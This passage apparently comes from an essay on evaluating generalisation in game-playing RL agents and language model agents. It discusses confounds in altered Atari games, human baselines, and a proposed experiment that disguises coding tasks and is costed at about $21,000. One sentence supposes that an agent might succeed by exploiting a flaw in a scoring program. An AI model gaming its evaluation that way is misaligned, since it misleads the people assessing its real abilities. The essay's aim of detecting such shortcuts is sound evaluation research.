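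Converting the agent's view to greyscale matters most when the task is altered by changing colours. A red boxer is obvious to a person, but in greyscale it could be nearly the same shade as the background. If so, PPO's fall from 99 points to −1 would show only that it could not see its own character. Researchers could check this in minutes by looking at the converted image.

Differences in experience could matter even more. Someone who has played one maze for years may have many more habits for a variation to disrupt than a beginner does, so experts might lose more than the 128 novices did, though probably not everything.

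Some of the agents' collapses also look less severe when compared with people's low scores. In the altered Pong, PPO scored −15, close to people's −12. In the altered Space Invaders, every agent that played from the ordinary screen still outscored people. The agents lost much of their advantage but did not necessarily fall below an ordinary player.

Freeway passes these checks better than most of the other games. The change did not depend on colour or remove a source of points, and people clearly had the skill. They may have been told about the stopped cars, but they could also see them at a glance. People and agents still had unequal chances to adapt. Giving the agents the same fifteen minutes would take little compute, because that is only 54,000 frames at the console's speed, a tiny fraction of the agents' 200 million.

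Even a clear failure shows only what an agent learned from its particular training. Firestone describes image networks that labeled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. After training on pictures where texture was unreliable, networks learned to use shape and labeled it as a cat. Similarly, a Pong agent has little reason to track the ball rather than the opponent's paddle if tracking either always works. Developers could train it against several kinds of opponent, then test it against a new kind. If it still failed, the training method would be a more likely cause than a lack of variety in opponents.

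### Do language model agents show the same pattern?

None of the agents in these experiments was a language model, and there are reasons to expect different results from language models. They are trained on a great deal of text about keys, doors and ladders, so disguising these objects might slow them down as it slows people, while it would barely affect an agent that starts with no prior knowledge. A language model can also reason about a change during the test, even if its training has ended.

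Opus 4.6 had a near-perfect score in one ARC-AGI-3 environment and scored zero in another. This does not show that the model used a shortcut in the first. The environments were different games, not two versions of one game, so the second may have needed a skill that the first did not.

A better test would start with tasks that an agent usually completes, such as fixing a bug in a program, and make two new versions of each. In the easier version, the instructions could name the file that contains the bug. The disguised version could give functions and variables meaningless names without changing how the program works. A different group of people would attempt each version.

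If people got faster on the easier version but the agent started to fail, the agent had probably relied on something in the original wording or layout. An agent that had succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program might also fail if the change removed that flaw. If both people and the agent struggled with the disguised version, both probably relied on the names, so this weakness would not be unique to the agent.

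The harness and the model's budget would have to stay the same across versions of the task. To address Millière and Rathkopf's concern about restrictive conditions, the budget should also be large enough that a slightly longer prompt doesn't cause a failure by itself.

The human attempts would be affordable. If individual solve times vary by a factor of about two, as METR's do, roughly 70 successful attempts per version would show whether the typical time had changed by more than about 25%. Researchers could spread these attempts over many tasks, as long as people attempted every version of each task. For one-hour tasks at $100 an hour, three versions would cost about $21,000 before bonuses and failed attempts.
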